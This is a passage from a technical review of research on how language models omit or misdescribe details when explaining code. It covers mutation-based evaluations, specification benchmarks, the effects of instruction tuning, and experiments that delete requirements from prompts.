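Each row covers 81 mutations but only three programs, so one unusual program could change its percentage a lot. The more complex programs also tended to be longer. The median program length was 60 lines for mutations that readers identified and 116 for those they missed. Neither the kind of mutation nor its position in the file had a significant effect overall.

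Such a drop could occur even if GPT-4 understood the long programs as well as the short ones. Suppose an explanation covers about 30 details whatever the program's size. It would include 75% of the details in a program with 40 of them, but only 18% in a program with 170. A person explaining a large program would leave things out too. The omissions would still be a problem for anyone who plans to rebuild the program from the explanation.

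The remaining 300 evaluations compared GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 on the same 150 mutations. The mutations came from 50 human-written programs in Less Basic Python Problems, a benchmark that is harder than HumanEval and consists mostly of single functions.

| Mutation | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Decision | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Value | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

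GPT-5.2 is much better, and it is no longer the newest model. More than half of its 22 misses were statement mutations. Khatib and colleagues didn't test it on the larger programs, where GPT-4 did worst.

The improvement may come partly from better bug detection. More than 48% of the GPT-5.2 explanations that revealed the mutation used words such as "bug" or "incorrect". A mutation to a standard algorithm usually breaks it, so the change stands out. A legitimate but unusual filter, like "positive" in the worked example, doesn't look like a mistake, so a model could be good at catching mutations and still leave such a filter out of its description.

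### Details left out and details assumed

Khatib and colleagues found two reasons for the failures. Sometimes the explanation was too general to cover the code that changed. In one program, a function follows a chain of parent nodes to the root and returns that root. The mutation changed `return i` to a bare `return`, so the function returned nothing when it reached the root. Both explanations described the search for the root, but neither mentioned a return value.

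In other cases, the explanation covered the changed part but was wrong. Merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, keeps a counter for its position in each half of the list. After a mutation removed the line that advances one of these counters, GPT-4 still described the counter as advancing. Another program still had the label "Wallet: " from its original version but printed the contents of customers' shopping carts under it, and GPT-4 said it printed wallet balances.

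In this report's terms, the missing return value is an omission, and the other two errors are misdescriptions. Khatib and colleagues also saw both kinds on the human-written programs, but don't report the share of each. The 50.7% of mutations that GPT-4 missed there is therefore not an omission rate.

The prompt, "Explain the following code snippet in plain English", set no length limit and included no short example to imitate, so an instruction to be brief can't explain these failures. The model's own tendency to write briefly could still explain the missing return value, but it explains the merge sort error poorly. GPT-4 described a step that was no longer in the code, when leaving it out would have been both shorter and more accurate. A better explanation is that the model recognised a familiar algorithm and described how it normally works.

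This fits the earlier argument that models fill gaps with whatever is most common. Here, though, GPT-4 did so while it had the code, before any detail could be lost between a writer and a reader.

The prompt wasn't entirely neutral about detail, though, because "plain English" suggests an explanation for someone who wants the general idea, and a model might reasonably leave out return values for that reader. Running the same mutations with a request for every return value and boundary case would show how much of the loss remains. We also can't tell from the detection rates alone whether GPT-5.2 understood the code better or simply wrote longer explanations.

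### Specifications that a computer can check

A precondition checks a function's input, and a postcondition checks its output. Both can be ordinary Python functions. Unlike an English sentence, a postcondition gives a definite yes or no for any result, so researchers can measure how much it leaves out.

They do this with a collection of right and wrong cases:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{\text{right cases accepted}}{\text{all right cases}} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{wrong cases rejected}}{\text{all wrong cases}}$$

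A wrong case can be a wrong output for some input or a whole program with a fault in it. Here are two possible postconditions for the worked example, with five cases:

| Input → output | Case | "−1 or a member of the list" | "the smallest even number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 2, 7] → 2 | right | accepts | accepts |
| [−4, 6] → 6 | right | accepts | rejects |
| [−4, 6] → −4 | wrong | accepts | accepts |
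| [4, 2, 7] → 4 | wrong | accepts | rejects |
| [4, 2, 7] → 0 | wrong | rejects | rejects |

The first postcondition has a correctness of 1 but a completeness of only 1/3. It is too loose because it leaves out nearly everything the function does. The second, taken from the short description, has a correctness of 1/2 and a completeness of 2/3. The missing word "positive" lowers both scores because the condition rejects the right answer for [−4, 6] and accepts the wrong one. Completeness is therefore a useful sign of omissions but not a pure measure of them.

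#### CodeSpecBench

*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 2,347 programming problems. Each model reads the problem statement and writes a precondition and a postcondition. Each problem has about 216 checks on average, including invalid inputs that the precondition should reject and wrong outputs that the postcondition should reject. The wrong outputs come from solutions written by models of varying ability, so they are mistakes that models actually make.

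Under the strict scoring, one wrong case that slips through makes the whole specification incomplete. These are the results for six of the models, in percent:

| Model | Accepts every right case | Rejects every wrong case | Does both | Average share of wrong cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 81.9 | 61.6 | 48.6 | 96.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0 | 54.6 | 47.8 | 95.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.5 | 53.4 | 44.0 | 95.4 |
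| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 84.8 | 47.5 | 41.8 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 | 74.9 | 54.0 | 41.6 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.8 | 35.4 | 24.9 | 82.7 |

All of these models date from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. Chen, Dai and colleagues conclude from the gap between the first two columns that models tend to write specifications that are too loose. By the measure in the last column, however, GPT-5-mini's specifications were too strict, because they rejected 96.5% of wrong cases on average but accepted only 88.4% of right ones.

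Both results make sense if one kind of failure affects a larger share of cases per specification than the other. About 38% of GPT-5-mini's specifications let at least one wrong case through, but across all problems only 3.5% of wrong cases got through, so those specifications let through about 9% of wrong cases on average. About 18% of its specifications rejected at least one right case, and by the same calculation, these rejected about 64% of right cases on average.

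The typical completeness failure is small, as one would expect if many of these specifications were sound apart from a lost edge case, though some of the gaps are in the preconditions. A missing boundary case affects only the few inputs that reach it, whereas a wrong assumption about the output type could easily spoil most cases.

In one of GPT-5's failures, for example, the problem was to decide whether someone can get from one square of a grid to another in exactly t steps, with diagonal steps allowed. The answer is usually yes if t is at least the distance. But if the start and the target are the same square and t is 1, the answer is no, because the person has to step away and can't get back in time. GPT-5's solution handled this exception, but its postcondition checked only that t was at least the distance, so it accepted the wrong answer.

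GPT-5 could clearly work out the exception, since it had written code for it, but it left the exception out when it wrote the postcondition separately. This is some evidence that a missing detail doesn't always mean the model failed to understand the problem.

The totals support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. GPT-5 solved 88.2% of these problems and wrote a fully correct and complete specification for 41.6%. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 91.3% and 41.8%. Part of the gap arises because a specification must also reject invalid inputs, which a solution never receives. In one problem, GPT-5-mini's postcondition rejected all 23 wrong outputs, but the specification failed because its precondition left out a guarantee about the input.

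CodeSpecBench also includes the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, where the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored only 20.2%. This score is weak evidence about omissions because the model also has to attach its checks to a running project, and many attempts failed at that step. When GPT-5-mini was given the attaching code for 198 of the bug reports, its score on them rose from 24.2% to 59.6%.

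#### Postconditions from descriptions and from code

In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) used a smaller and newer set of 40 problems adapted from HumanEval, many of which they changed so that a model couldn't rely on having seen the original. For example, a task about numbers with no even digits became one about numbers with a digit divisible by k, where 0 always counts as divisible. They prompted the model to state the postcondition in English, then write it in Python.

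Each of 24 models had ten attempts per task. An attempt counted only if it classified every test correctly, so the postcondition had to be correct and complete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 78% of its attempts accepted across preconditions and postconditions. The best open models, Gemma 3 and Athene, reached 47%. These models are older than the ones in CodeSpecBench. Many of the open models' attempts failed because the code was broken or did not follow the instructions, not because conditions were missing.

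No model solved a task about finding the string with the longest "stutter", which the description defines as a run of the same letter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close, passing 93% of the tests. They failed the three tests that checked whether only letters count, because their postconditions also counted "11" as a stutter. The letters-only condition is a filter, like "positive", and the models lost it even though the full description was in the prompt. Prasetya and colleagues add that a human programmer might have missed it too.

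In both benchmarks, a model turns a problem statement into conditions, so any loss happens between the specification and the code. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) also tests how well models derive conditions from code, which matters for describing existing code. The benchmark has 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects, and the model receives the code, the programmer's comment or both.

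They measured completeness with mutations, but judged it automatically. A set of postconditions counted as complete if it held for the original method and failed for all of roughly 24 faulty versions. GPT-5 had the highest completeness of the five models, at most 17% on Python and 43% on Java. For most models, fewer than half of the sets that held for the original were also complete.

The figures are low partly because a single surviving faulty version is enough to fail. They also measure formal conditions rather than prose, and a model may be better at writing "or −1 if there is none" in a sentence than at expressing it in a specification language that was rare in its training data. The result still shows that a set of true statements about a method can easily leave out much of what the method does.

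### What each method overlooks

Suppose a description of the worked example includes the filter and leaves out only the −1. It is accurate under Kang and colleagues' standard, because "returns the smallest positive even number" contains nothing false. Cao and colleagues would probably have labelled it partially correct, but only if they noticed the omission. A reader can find a false statement by checking what the description says, but finding an omission requires going through the code and looking for each behaviour in the description.

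Kang and colleagues propose automating part of the reading by having a language model write tests from the comment and then running them on the code. Comments that misdescribed the code's behaviour led to clearly more failed tests than accurate comments did. But the method overlooks omissions, because a comment that leaves out the −1 doesn't prompt the model to test a list with no positive even number.

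A mutation test would catch the missing −1 only if a mutation changed that value. If all the mutations affected the filter, the description would pass every time. The test also can't detect statements that are wrong for both versions of the program. Khatib and colleagues made three changes to each human-written program, and most of the programs have far more details than that, so their rates apply to a sample of details, not to whole descriptions.

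Testing an executable specification can miss errors that its wrong cases don't cover. If none of them involves a list like [3, 5], a postcondition that ignores the −1 will look complete. Prasetya and colleagues found this problem even with hand-written tests that ran every branch of the reference programs. Automatically generated tests then exposed faults in 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet postconditions that had passed the hand-written ones.

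The methods also differ in what they show about the cause. The hand check of 400 descriptions can't separate a model's own habits from the effect of a sentence limit. The benchmarks of executable conditions avoid this problem but use code instead of ordinary prose. Kang and colleagues and Khatib and colleagues both asked for ordinary explanations of any length, but of their two methods, only the mutation tests can reveal omissions. A count of the two kinds of failure in those tests would be the most useful addition.

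## Does instruction tuning cause the omissions?

If instruction tuning caused the omissions, a foundation model should describe code more completely than the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The round-trip experiments with IdentityChain include two such pairs, both from Meta's Code Llama family. Min and colleagues report SC₁ for each, the percentage of problems whose chains survived one round:

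| Model | HumanEvalPlus, foundation | HumanEvalPlus, instruct | MBPP, foundation | MBPP, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 22.1 | 17.8 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Code Llama 13B | 17.8 | 40.5 | 47.9 | 50.2 |

The tuned version did worse at 7B and better at 13B. Two of the four differences are small enough to be chance (36 problems against 29 for the 7B pair on HumanEvalPlus, and 123 against 129 for the 13B pair on MBPP). The other two are too large to be chance, and they are in opposite directions. So either the effect of tuning depends heavily on model size, or something else produced the differences.

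The difference in prompts is one possible explanation. The foundation models saw only a worked example, while the tuned models also got general instructions, all in a chat format. Min and colleagues also customised the template for each model, so the prompt changed along with the training. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B solved 39.6% of Java problems with a minimal system prompt and 14.4% when the prompt also contained examples. That 25-point drop, with no change to the model, is larger than any gap in the table. The task was to write code, not describe it, but each round trip involves both.

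StarChat-Beta and StarCoderBase can't serve as a third pair for isolating the effect of instruction tuning. Min and colleagues list StarChat-Beta as the instruction-tuned version of StarCoderBase, but according to Hugging Face's *Model Card for StarChat-β*, the developers tuned it from StarCoderPlus, a different model that Min and colleagues didn't test. If the pairing were valid, it would be the strongest evidence against tuning in the study, because StarChat-Beta had an SC₁ of 14.8% on MBPP, against 44.7% for the 15B StarCoderBase.

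Even the two valid pairs provide little evidence about omissions, since a broken chain can have other causes. Each model described its own first program, so the two versions in a pair often described different code. All these models are also from 2023.

### Tuned models often fail by writing too much

*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs from two later families, Qwen2.5-Coder in four sizes and DeepSeek-Coder in three. It used two kinds of task, neither of which requires a description. In infilling, the model writes a missing piece in the middle of existing code. In completion, it continues from the start of a function, guided by a docstring or comment.

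Tuned models generally did worse at infilling and better at completion. For example, after tuning, the 14B Qwen model's score fell from 73.3% to 54.9% on HumanEval infilling but rose from 36.1% to 63.6% on ClassEval method completion. If tuning made models miss details in docstrings, completion scores should have fallen.

To see how the models failed, two of the researchers sorted samples of 50 failures per model and benchmark into four types:

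- extra or redundant code
- irrelevant text mixed into the code
- stray formatting tokens
- "functional mismatch", meaning code that runs but does the wrong thing, or is incomplete

None of these corresponds to a dropped condition. A lost filter or a missing −1 would count as a functional mismatch, along with every other logic error.

The clearest change after tuning was an increase in extra code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval infilling, extra code accounted for 10% of the foundation model's failures and 48% of the tuned model's. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the share rose from 42% to 94%.

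These are shares of failures, so a type can shrink as a share while becoming more common overall. Multiplying each share by the model's failure rate gives a rough estimate of how often functional mismatches occurred across all problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in percent:

| Benchmark | All failures, foundation | All failures, instruct | Functional mismatch, foundation | Functional mismatch, instruct |
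|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval infilling | 29 | 38 | 23 | 20 |
| SAFIM infilling | 52 | 54 | 41 | 38 |
| ClassEval infilling | 20 | 25 | 20 | 23 |
| ClassEval completion | 64 | 42 | 27 | 18 |
| BigCodeBench completion | 60 | 54 | 58 | 50 |

These results show no sign that instruction tuning made models drop more conditions. The failure type that would include dropped conditions became more common only on ClassEval infilling, where the scoring requires an exact copy of the original line and so rejects correct alternatives. But each sample had 50 failures, so differences of a few points mean little. Each failure also got a single label, so a program labeled as having extra code could be missing a condition too.

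(The DeepSeek results are harder to use. On HumanEval infilling, the tuned 6.7B model has a lower pass rate than its foundation model, 47.0% against 67.8%. Yet a problem-by-problem comparison in the same paper has the tuned model alone solving 81 problems and the foundation model alone solving 37, which would make the tuned model better.)

### Preference training usually favours longer answers

Instruction tuning in the narrow sense trains a model to imitate written answers. Chat models often also go through preference training. People, or another model, choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict those choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If those choices favored short answers, the language model could learn to leave out details.

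Most of the evidence suggests that instruction tuning isn't the cause. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings that longer answers are over-represented among preferred answers, and that models' outputs grow longer as they are trained on these preferences. Outputs also grew longer in a study that replaced learned preferences with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that reward including something, and answers that met more of these criteria tended to be longer. Such a rubric would encourage a model to mention the −1 if one of the criteria called for it.

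Developers have responded with countermeasures that could create the opposite problem. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances the training data by length and adds a length penalty, and *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes other methods that subtract a penalty from the reward. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics, where a correct answer can be short or long. An older reward model favoured the longer answers, but some state-of-the-art ones penalised them.

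Reinforcement learning can also push models toward either shorter or longer answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) discusses a quirk of GRPO, a common training method, that gives longer answers less influence. The paper explains that a short correct answer therefore gets more reinforcement than a long correct one, so training only on correct answers favours brevity. A short wrong answer likewise gets more punishment than a long wrong one, so training only on wrong answers favours length.

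So preference training is a poor general explanation for brevity, though it could explain it in a model whose developers penalised length too strongly. None of these papers measured descriptions of code.

### What matters is the tuning data

*OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes a better-controlled comparison by starting from one foundation model, StarCoder, and changing only the tuning data. One of its tests is a round trip that begins with correct HumanEval functions. The prompt limited each explanation to the length of the function's original docstring, and the researchers deleted any stretch of 20 or more characters copied from the code.

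One of the datasets, xP3x, contains many short answers. Models tuned on it developed "a bias for short answers", and tuning on a mix of xP3x and ordinary chat data gave a comparatively low score on the round trip. This is the most direct evidence here that tuning can teach a model to be too brief. It is more convincing because the length limit, which cut off explanations that were too long, should have favoured a concise model. But the datasets differ in more than answer length, and Muennighoff and colleagues didn't count omissions.

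The same experiment shows why a foundation model is a difficult baseline. Untuned StarCoder scored zero because it wrote more code instead of an explanation, and a version tuned only on answers made of code did poorly for the same reason. The improvement from tuning therefore came mostly from teaching the model to write a description at all, rather than a better one.

In *InverseCoder*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tuned models on descriptions that the models had written themselves. They began with Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder models that they had already tuned on about 110,000 instructions and answers from GPT-4. Each tuned model wrote ten new instructions for every piece of code in its training data and judged whether each instruction matched the code. For each piece, the researchers kept the instruction with the highest probability of a "yes". They then tuned a fresh copy of the foundation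 model on about 90,000 of these new pairs, followed by the original data.

They measured self-consistency in almost the same way as IdentityChain does over one round, and compared it with ordinary coding accuracy. All figures are percentages:

| Measure | Code Llama, original tuning | Code Llama, with own descriptions | DeepSeek-Coder, original tuning | DeepSeek-Coder, with own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
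| Self-consistency, MBPP | 69.0 | 76.0 | 76.1 | 80.4 |
| Self-consistency, MBPP+ | 65.6 | 73.5 | 69.7 | 75.3 |
| pass@1, MBPP+ | 59.3 | 60.1 | 67.5 | 69.0 |

Self-consistency on MBPP+ rose by 7.9 and 5.6 points, while accuracy rose by only 0.8 and 1.5, so better coding in general doesn't seem to explain most of the gain in self-consistency. More tuning made the round trip more reliable here, which rules out the claim that instruction tuning always makes it less reliable.

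That doesn't mean the descriptions became more complete. The new training pairs use the description as the input and the code as the answer, so the model practised reading its own descriptions, not writing them. For example, if "returns the smallest even number" is paired with code that returns −1 when there are no even numbers, training teaches the model to supply the −1 when it reads such a sentence. In the earlier formula, this raises d, the chance that the model fills a gap correctly, but leaves the omission rate o unchanged.

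A smaller check in the same paper tests the descriptions more directly. Wu and colleagues had people write code from 30 descriptions by each of the two originally tuned models. The code was correct for 26 of the Code Llama descriptions and 24 of the DeepSeek ones. People rarely make coding errors on functions this simple, so perhaps 13% to 20% of the descriptions left out or misstated something that the tests checked. The true share may be higher, because people also fill gaps with sensible guesses. There is no matching figure for the foundation models, so this check can't show what tuning changed either.

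### Causes that don't depend on tuning

**Prompts and examples.** Many of the experiments in earlier sections asked for one sentence, set a character limit or gave a short docstring as an example to follow. *Evaluating Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models on Code Comprehension and Generation* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how much one example can matter. Instruction-tuned models wrote comments for 100 functions, and the table gives the percentage of comments that ChatGPT judged better than the programmer's own.

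| Model | No example | Hand-written example | Random example from real projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-15B | 71 | 72 | 53 |
| Vicuna-13B | 63 | 42 | 23 |
| Vicuna-7B | 48 | 65 | 26 |
| CodeAlpaca-7B | 9 | 27 | 26 |

The three models that did well without an example wrote worse comments when the prompt included a real programmer's comment as an example. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt distracted the models. But hand-written examples, which also lengthen the prompt, did much less harm. It seems at least as likely that the models imitated the terse style of real comments, though this is a guess because the study didn't measure length or omissions. CodeAlpaca improved with either kind of example.

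**Training on uninformative docstrings.** Foundation models learn what a docstring looks like from public code, where many docstrings add little to the function's name. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, tested how little by changing the code that a model saw and comparing its summaries with programmers' docstrings. These are BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

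| What the model saw | CodeT5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| the whole function | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| the whole function under another function's name | 11.3 | 21.2 |
| only the first line, with the name and inputs | 13.9 | 18.2 |

Llama 2 still reached 81% of its original BLEU score when it saw only the function's first line, without the body. A model can't learn about a filter or a default return value from that line unless the function's name reveals it. The programmers' docstrings must therefore contain few such details, or at least few that BLEU rewards. A model trained on such docstrings would have learned to restate the function's name.

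CodeT5 seems to have learned to rely more on function names than on code. Haldar and Hockenmaier had trained it specifically on these docstrings, and it did better with the right name and no code than with all the code under the wrong name. Llama 2 did better with the code under the wrong name, so it was clearly using the code. CodeT5 is also about 300 times smaller, which may explain part of the difference. Llama 2's prompt asked for "short documentation" and included ten real docstrings, so the study can't separate the effect of its training from that of the prompt.

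This cause would operate before any instruction tuning. Tuning on fuller explanations might even weaken it.

Models may omit details because they don't track what the code does well enough. A model can't describe a branch it hasn't processed, which is how Min and colleagues explain the missing "else" branches in their experiments. GPT-4 also described a merge sort step that the mutation study had deleted, which is hard to explain otherwise. In some of Haldar and Hockenmaier's cases, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 described a function correctly, but followed the function's name instead when the researchers replaced it with a false one. Weak tracking can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini Pro mentioned a condition in one description and left it out of another, given the same code and prompt.

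These causes can also combine. A model that understands a branch only vaguely will probably omit it first when prompted for a one-sentence description.

### An experiment that could settle it

In the experiment, researchers should tune several copies of one foundation model so that they know exactly how the copies differ. Chang and colleagues showed that this is practical by tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on public data and saving 12 versions along the way, the first after about 20 minutes of training. To test the effect of brevity directly, researchers could train one copy on short answers and another on long answers to the same instructions.

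Every copy and the untuned model would then describe the same functions under the same prompt. The functions should have neutral names, as in IdentityChain. The untuned model might write code instead of prose, but the researchers can prevent this by supplying the first words of the answer for every model. *InverseCoder* does this with openings such as "Write a". It also used an untuned Code Llama to describe code. Tuning the model on its own descriptions raised its HumanEval+ score from 35.4% to 50.6%, so the descriptions must have been reasonably informative.

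Researchers need to test the models both with a fixed description length and with no set length. Fixing the length shows whether tuning changes which details a model includes. But tuning may also cause omissions by making descriptions shorter, and fixing the length would remove that effect.

To count omissions, people would list each function's behaviours from the code before seeing any description. Judges who don't know which model wrote a description would then mark every behaviour as correct, wrong or missing. The possible causes predict different results:

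| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning in itself | Every tuned copy omits more than the foundation model, even at equal length |
| Short answers in the tuning data | The copy tuned on short answers omits more, mainly when it chooses its own length |
| The prompt | All versions omit much more when the prompt asks for one sentence |
| Uninformative docstrings | The foundation model omits many details too, especially when the prompt asks for a docstring |
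| Weak tracking of the code | Omissions persist when the prompt asks for every behaviour and allows plenty of room, often alongside false statements |

Detecting a small difference would take a fairly large sample. Suppose the foundation model leaves out 20% of the behaviours and a tuned copy leaves out 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 1,100 behaviours, assuming the behaviours are independent. At four per function, that is around 270 functions, more than HumanEval contains. A difference of ten points would need only about 290 behaviours, or some 70 functions.

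## What models write when the description is incomplete

A missing condition does no harm if the model that reads the description restores it. The chance that this happens is d in the earlier formula. In some experiments, researchers come close to measuring d by deleting requirements from benchmark problems, having models write code from the remaining text, and running the original tests.

### Deleting requirements

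For *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite every HumanEval and MBPP problem in three ways. An incomplete version leaves out at least one requirement or key detail, an ambiguous version has several plausible readings, and a contradictory version makes demands that conflict. Five researchers read the whole set. They judged 85% of the rewritten descriptions natural and found the intended flaw in 93%, and the team corrected the rest by hand. Seven models then wrote code from each version. These are the pass@1 scores for the full and incomplete text, in percent:

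| Model | HumanEval, full | HumanEval, incomplete | MBPP, full | MBPP, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 37.8 | 25.0 | 31.9 | 19.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | 50.0 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 75.6 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct | 71.3 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 79.3 | 56.1 | 46.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 86.0 | 61.1 | 50.3 | 31.2 |
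| GPT-4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 38.6 | 10.4 |

On HumanEval, ambiguous text lowered every model's score slightly more than incomplete text did. Contradictory text left scores between 4.3% and 9.1%, but a description that contradicts itself has no right answer, so those scores say little about the models. (GPT-4's MBPP scores also look odd, since it did worse than a 7B model on the full text.)

On HumanEval, almost as many programs ran as before, but more of them gave wrong answers. On MBPP, the share of programs that ran at all also fell by 13 to 18 points for the six open models, which accounts for most of the drop in their scores. The models may have changed the functions' inputs, as in one of the paper's examples. When the word "triangular" was lost from a problem about the volume of a triangular prism, the model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input, which doesn't fit tests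 that supply the triangle's measurements. A lost filter would rarely make a program crash. The HumanEval results are therefore probably the better guide to lost conditions, because the first line of each function there normally fixes its inputs.

Incomplete descriptions also hurt newer models. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) reused the incomplete MBPP descriptions with the larger MBPP+ test set, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass@1 fell from 79.7% to 39.1%. On a separate set of underspecified HumanEval problems, its pass@1 fell only from 92.9% to 87.9%. Richter and Papadakis attribute the smaller drop to the input-output examples in HumanEval's prompts, which partly make up for the missing words.

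Those HumanEval problems come from Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, who aimed to delete exactly one requirement from each problem. They also counted how many solutions changed from right to wrong, which makes it possible to estimate d:

| Model | Solved with full text | Still solved after the deletion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 158 | 141 | 89% |
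| Claude Sonnet 4 | 157 | 138 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 140 | 116 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 119 | 87 | 73% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 61 | 41 | 67% |

(The paper's list of changes labels the first model GPT-4o-mini, but the counts match GPT-5-mini's scores.)

A d of 0.88 is almost certainly too high for a bare one-sentence summary. The examples and function names stayed in the prompt, models may have memorised some of these problems, and some deletions probably removed a requirement that HumanEval's tests don't check. If d were 0.88, only about one omission in eight would cause a failure, so descriptions would omit tested details about eight times as often as a count of failures would indicate.

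### When a shorter prompt does no harm

Akli and colleagues made the same kind of deletion in 1,055 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Pass@1 fell by an average of only 0.9 points across ten models, compared with 11.8 on HumanEval. A contest problem has a prose description, a list of constraints, an exact input and output format, and several worked samples. These parts overlap, so a model can often recover a requirement deleted from one part from another.

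Many of the deleted lines also had no effect on the right answer. For example, "Each value is at most 10⁹" limits the size of the inputs but doesn't specify what to return, so a correct program usually stays correct without it. Removing the word "positive" from the worked example, however, changes which program is right.

The small average drop is the net result of changes in both directions. Across the ten models, 387 solutions went from right to wrong and 294 from wrong to right. Akli and colleagues argue that some solutions improved because the deleted text had misled the model. In one problem, a traveller has to visit every city in a road network by the shortest possible route. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path from the starting city. With the full text, the model subtracted the longest single road instead. After the researchers deleted the upper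 limit on road lengths, the model subtracted the longest path and passed. In their account, the limit, together with a warning about large numbers, had pushed the model towards a memorised shortcut.

That may be true of this problem, but the overall numbers are weak evidence that deleting requirements helps. The researchers also tested prompts with typos and formatting noise, which leave every requirement in place. Subtracting the other categories from the study's totals leaves 296 solutions that went from wrong to right because of noise alone, about the same as the 294 for deleted requirements. Any small change to a prompt seems to flip some borderline solutions.

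Akli and colleagues give more weight to the 27 problems that improved for at least two models. But if each model's improvements had fallen on problems at random, about 30 problems would have improved for two or more models. Deletion also clearly harmed GPT-5-mini, one of the strongest models, which lost 105 correct solutions and gained 65. The researchers call their study exploratory and say that controlled experiments are still needed to confirm the causes.

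### Summaries that remove a bug

Losing a detail can help when the detail is a mistake. Suppose a programmer typed `n >= 0` instead of `n > 0` in the worked example, so that the function returns 0 for [0, 4]. A model might still describe it as "returns the smallest positive even number", and code written from that description would correctly return 4. But the description also omits the −1, so the new code would have a different fault.

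Twist (2025), in *Summary-Mediated Repair*, tested whether this works as a way of fixing bugs. Eight models summarised 164 HumanEval functions, each with one bug that people had inserted. The same model then rewrote the function from its name and the summary, without the code. For comparison, each model also repaired the code directly. Neither method included the original specification. These are the average shares of functions repaired:

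| Method | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Direct repair | 52.4% |
| Plain summary | 37.9% |
| One-sentence summary | 33.9% |
| Summary that infers the expected behaviour | 38.3% |
| Summary with a warning that the code might have bugs | 43.8% |
| Summary with notice that the code has at least one bug | 57.4% |

Plain summaries removed many bugs, but with every model they repaired fewer functions than direct repair. The only style that beat direct repair on average was telling the model that a bug was making a test fail. This probably helped because the model examined the code more closely, not because detail was lost.

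Two of the prompts differed only in a one-sentence limit, so comparing them is more informative about omissions. The limit lowered the repair rate for six models and left it unchanged for two. It therefore seems to have removed more correct details than bugs, though Twist didn't inspect the summaries for omissions.

The order reversed when models tried to repair their own failed solutions to MBPP problems. They fixed 4.3% of these failures on average with one-sentence summaries and 2.1% with plain summaries. A faithful summary of a wrong solution passes the misunderstanding on to the next program, while a vaguer one lets the model guess again. Twist suggests much the same explanation. But the repair rates are so low that the difference is only a few dozen programs across all eight models.

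### Writing out the task before coding

A model can also lose a condition when it restates a task in its own words before writing code. Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Fixing Large Language Models' Specification Misunderstanding for Better Code Generation*, built a method called μFiX to catch such errors. It has these steps:

1. The model explains how the task turns the input of each example test into the expected output.
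2. The method hides the expected outputs, and the model works them out again from its explanation alone.
3. If an output is wrong, the model revises the explanation.
4. The model writes code from the original task and the explanation, and the method runs the code on the example tests.
5. If a test fails, the model summarises its own code, compares the summary with the explanation, rewrites the explanation and tries again.

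If one of the examples were "[3, 5] gives −1", the second step would catch a −1 missing from the explanation. An explanation that mentions only the smallest positive even number doesn't account for that output.

With ChatGPT, μFiX raised pass@1 on HumanEval+ from 66.5% to 80.5%. Without steps 2 and 3, the score was 73.8%, so correcting the explanation before coding helped. The effect was larger on APPS, a set of harder contest problems, where the full method scored 35.7%, compared with 24.3% without the check. These models are now old, and Tian and colleagues don't report how often an explanation failed the check or how often the fault was a missed condition, so we can't tell from these results how common omissions were.

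Restating the task without a check helped much less in *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, wrote an analysis of each contest problem and then coded from it. Their own analyses didn't significantly improve the code, and a flawed one could make it worse. Analyses by human experts helped much more. The models' analyses were correct more often than their code, by up to 20%. Like Tian and colleagues, the researchers don't count missed conditions.

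Both methods keep the original task in the prompt. When only a short description remains, any check has to work without the original.

### Looking for disagreement

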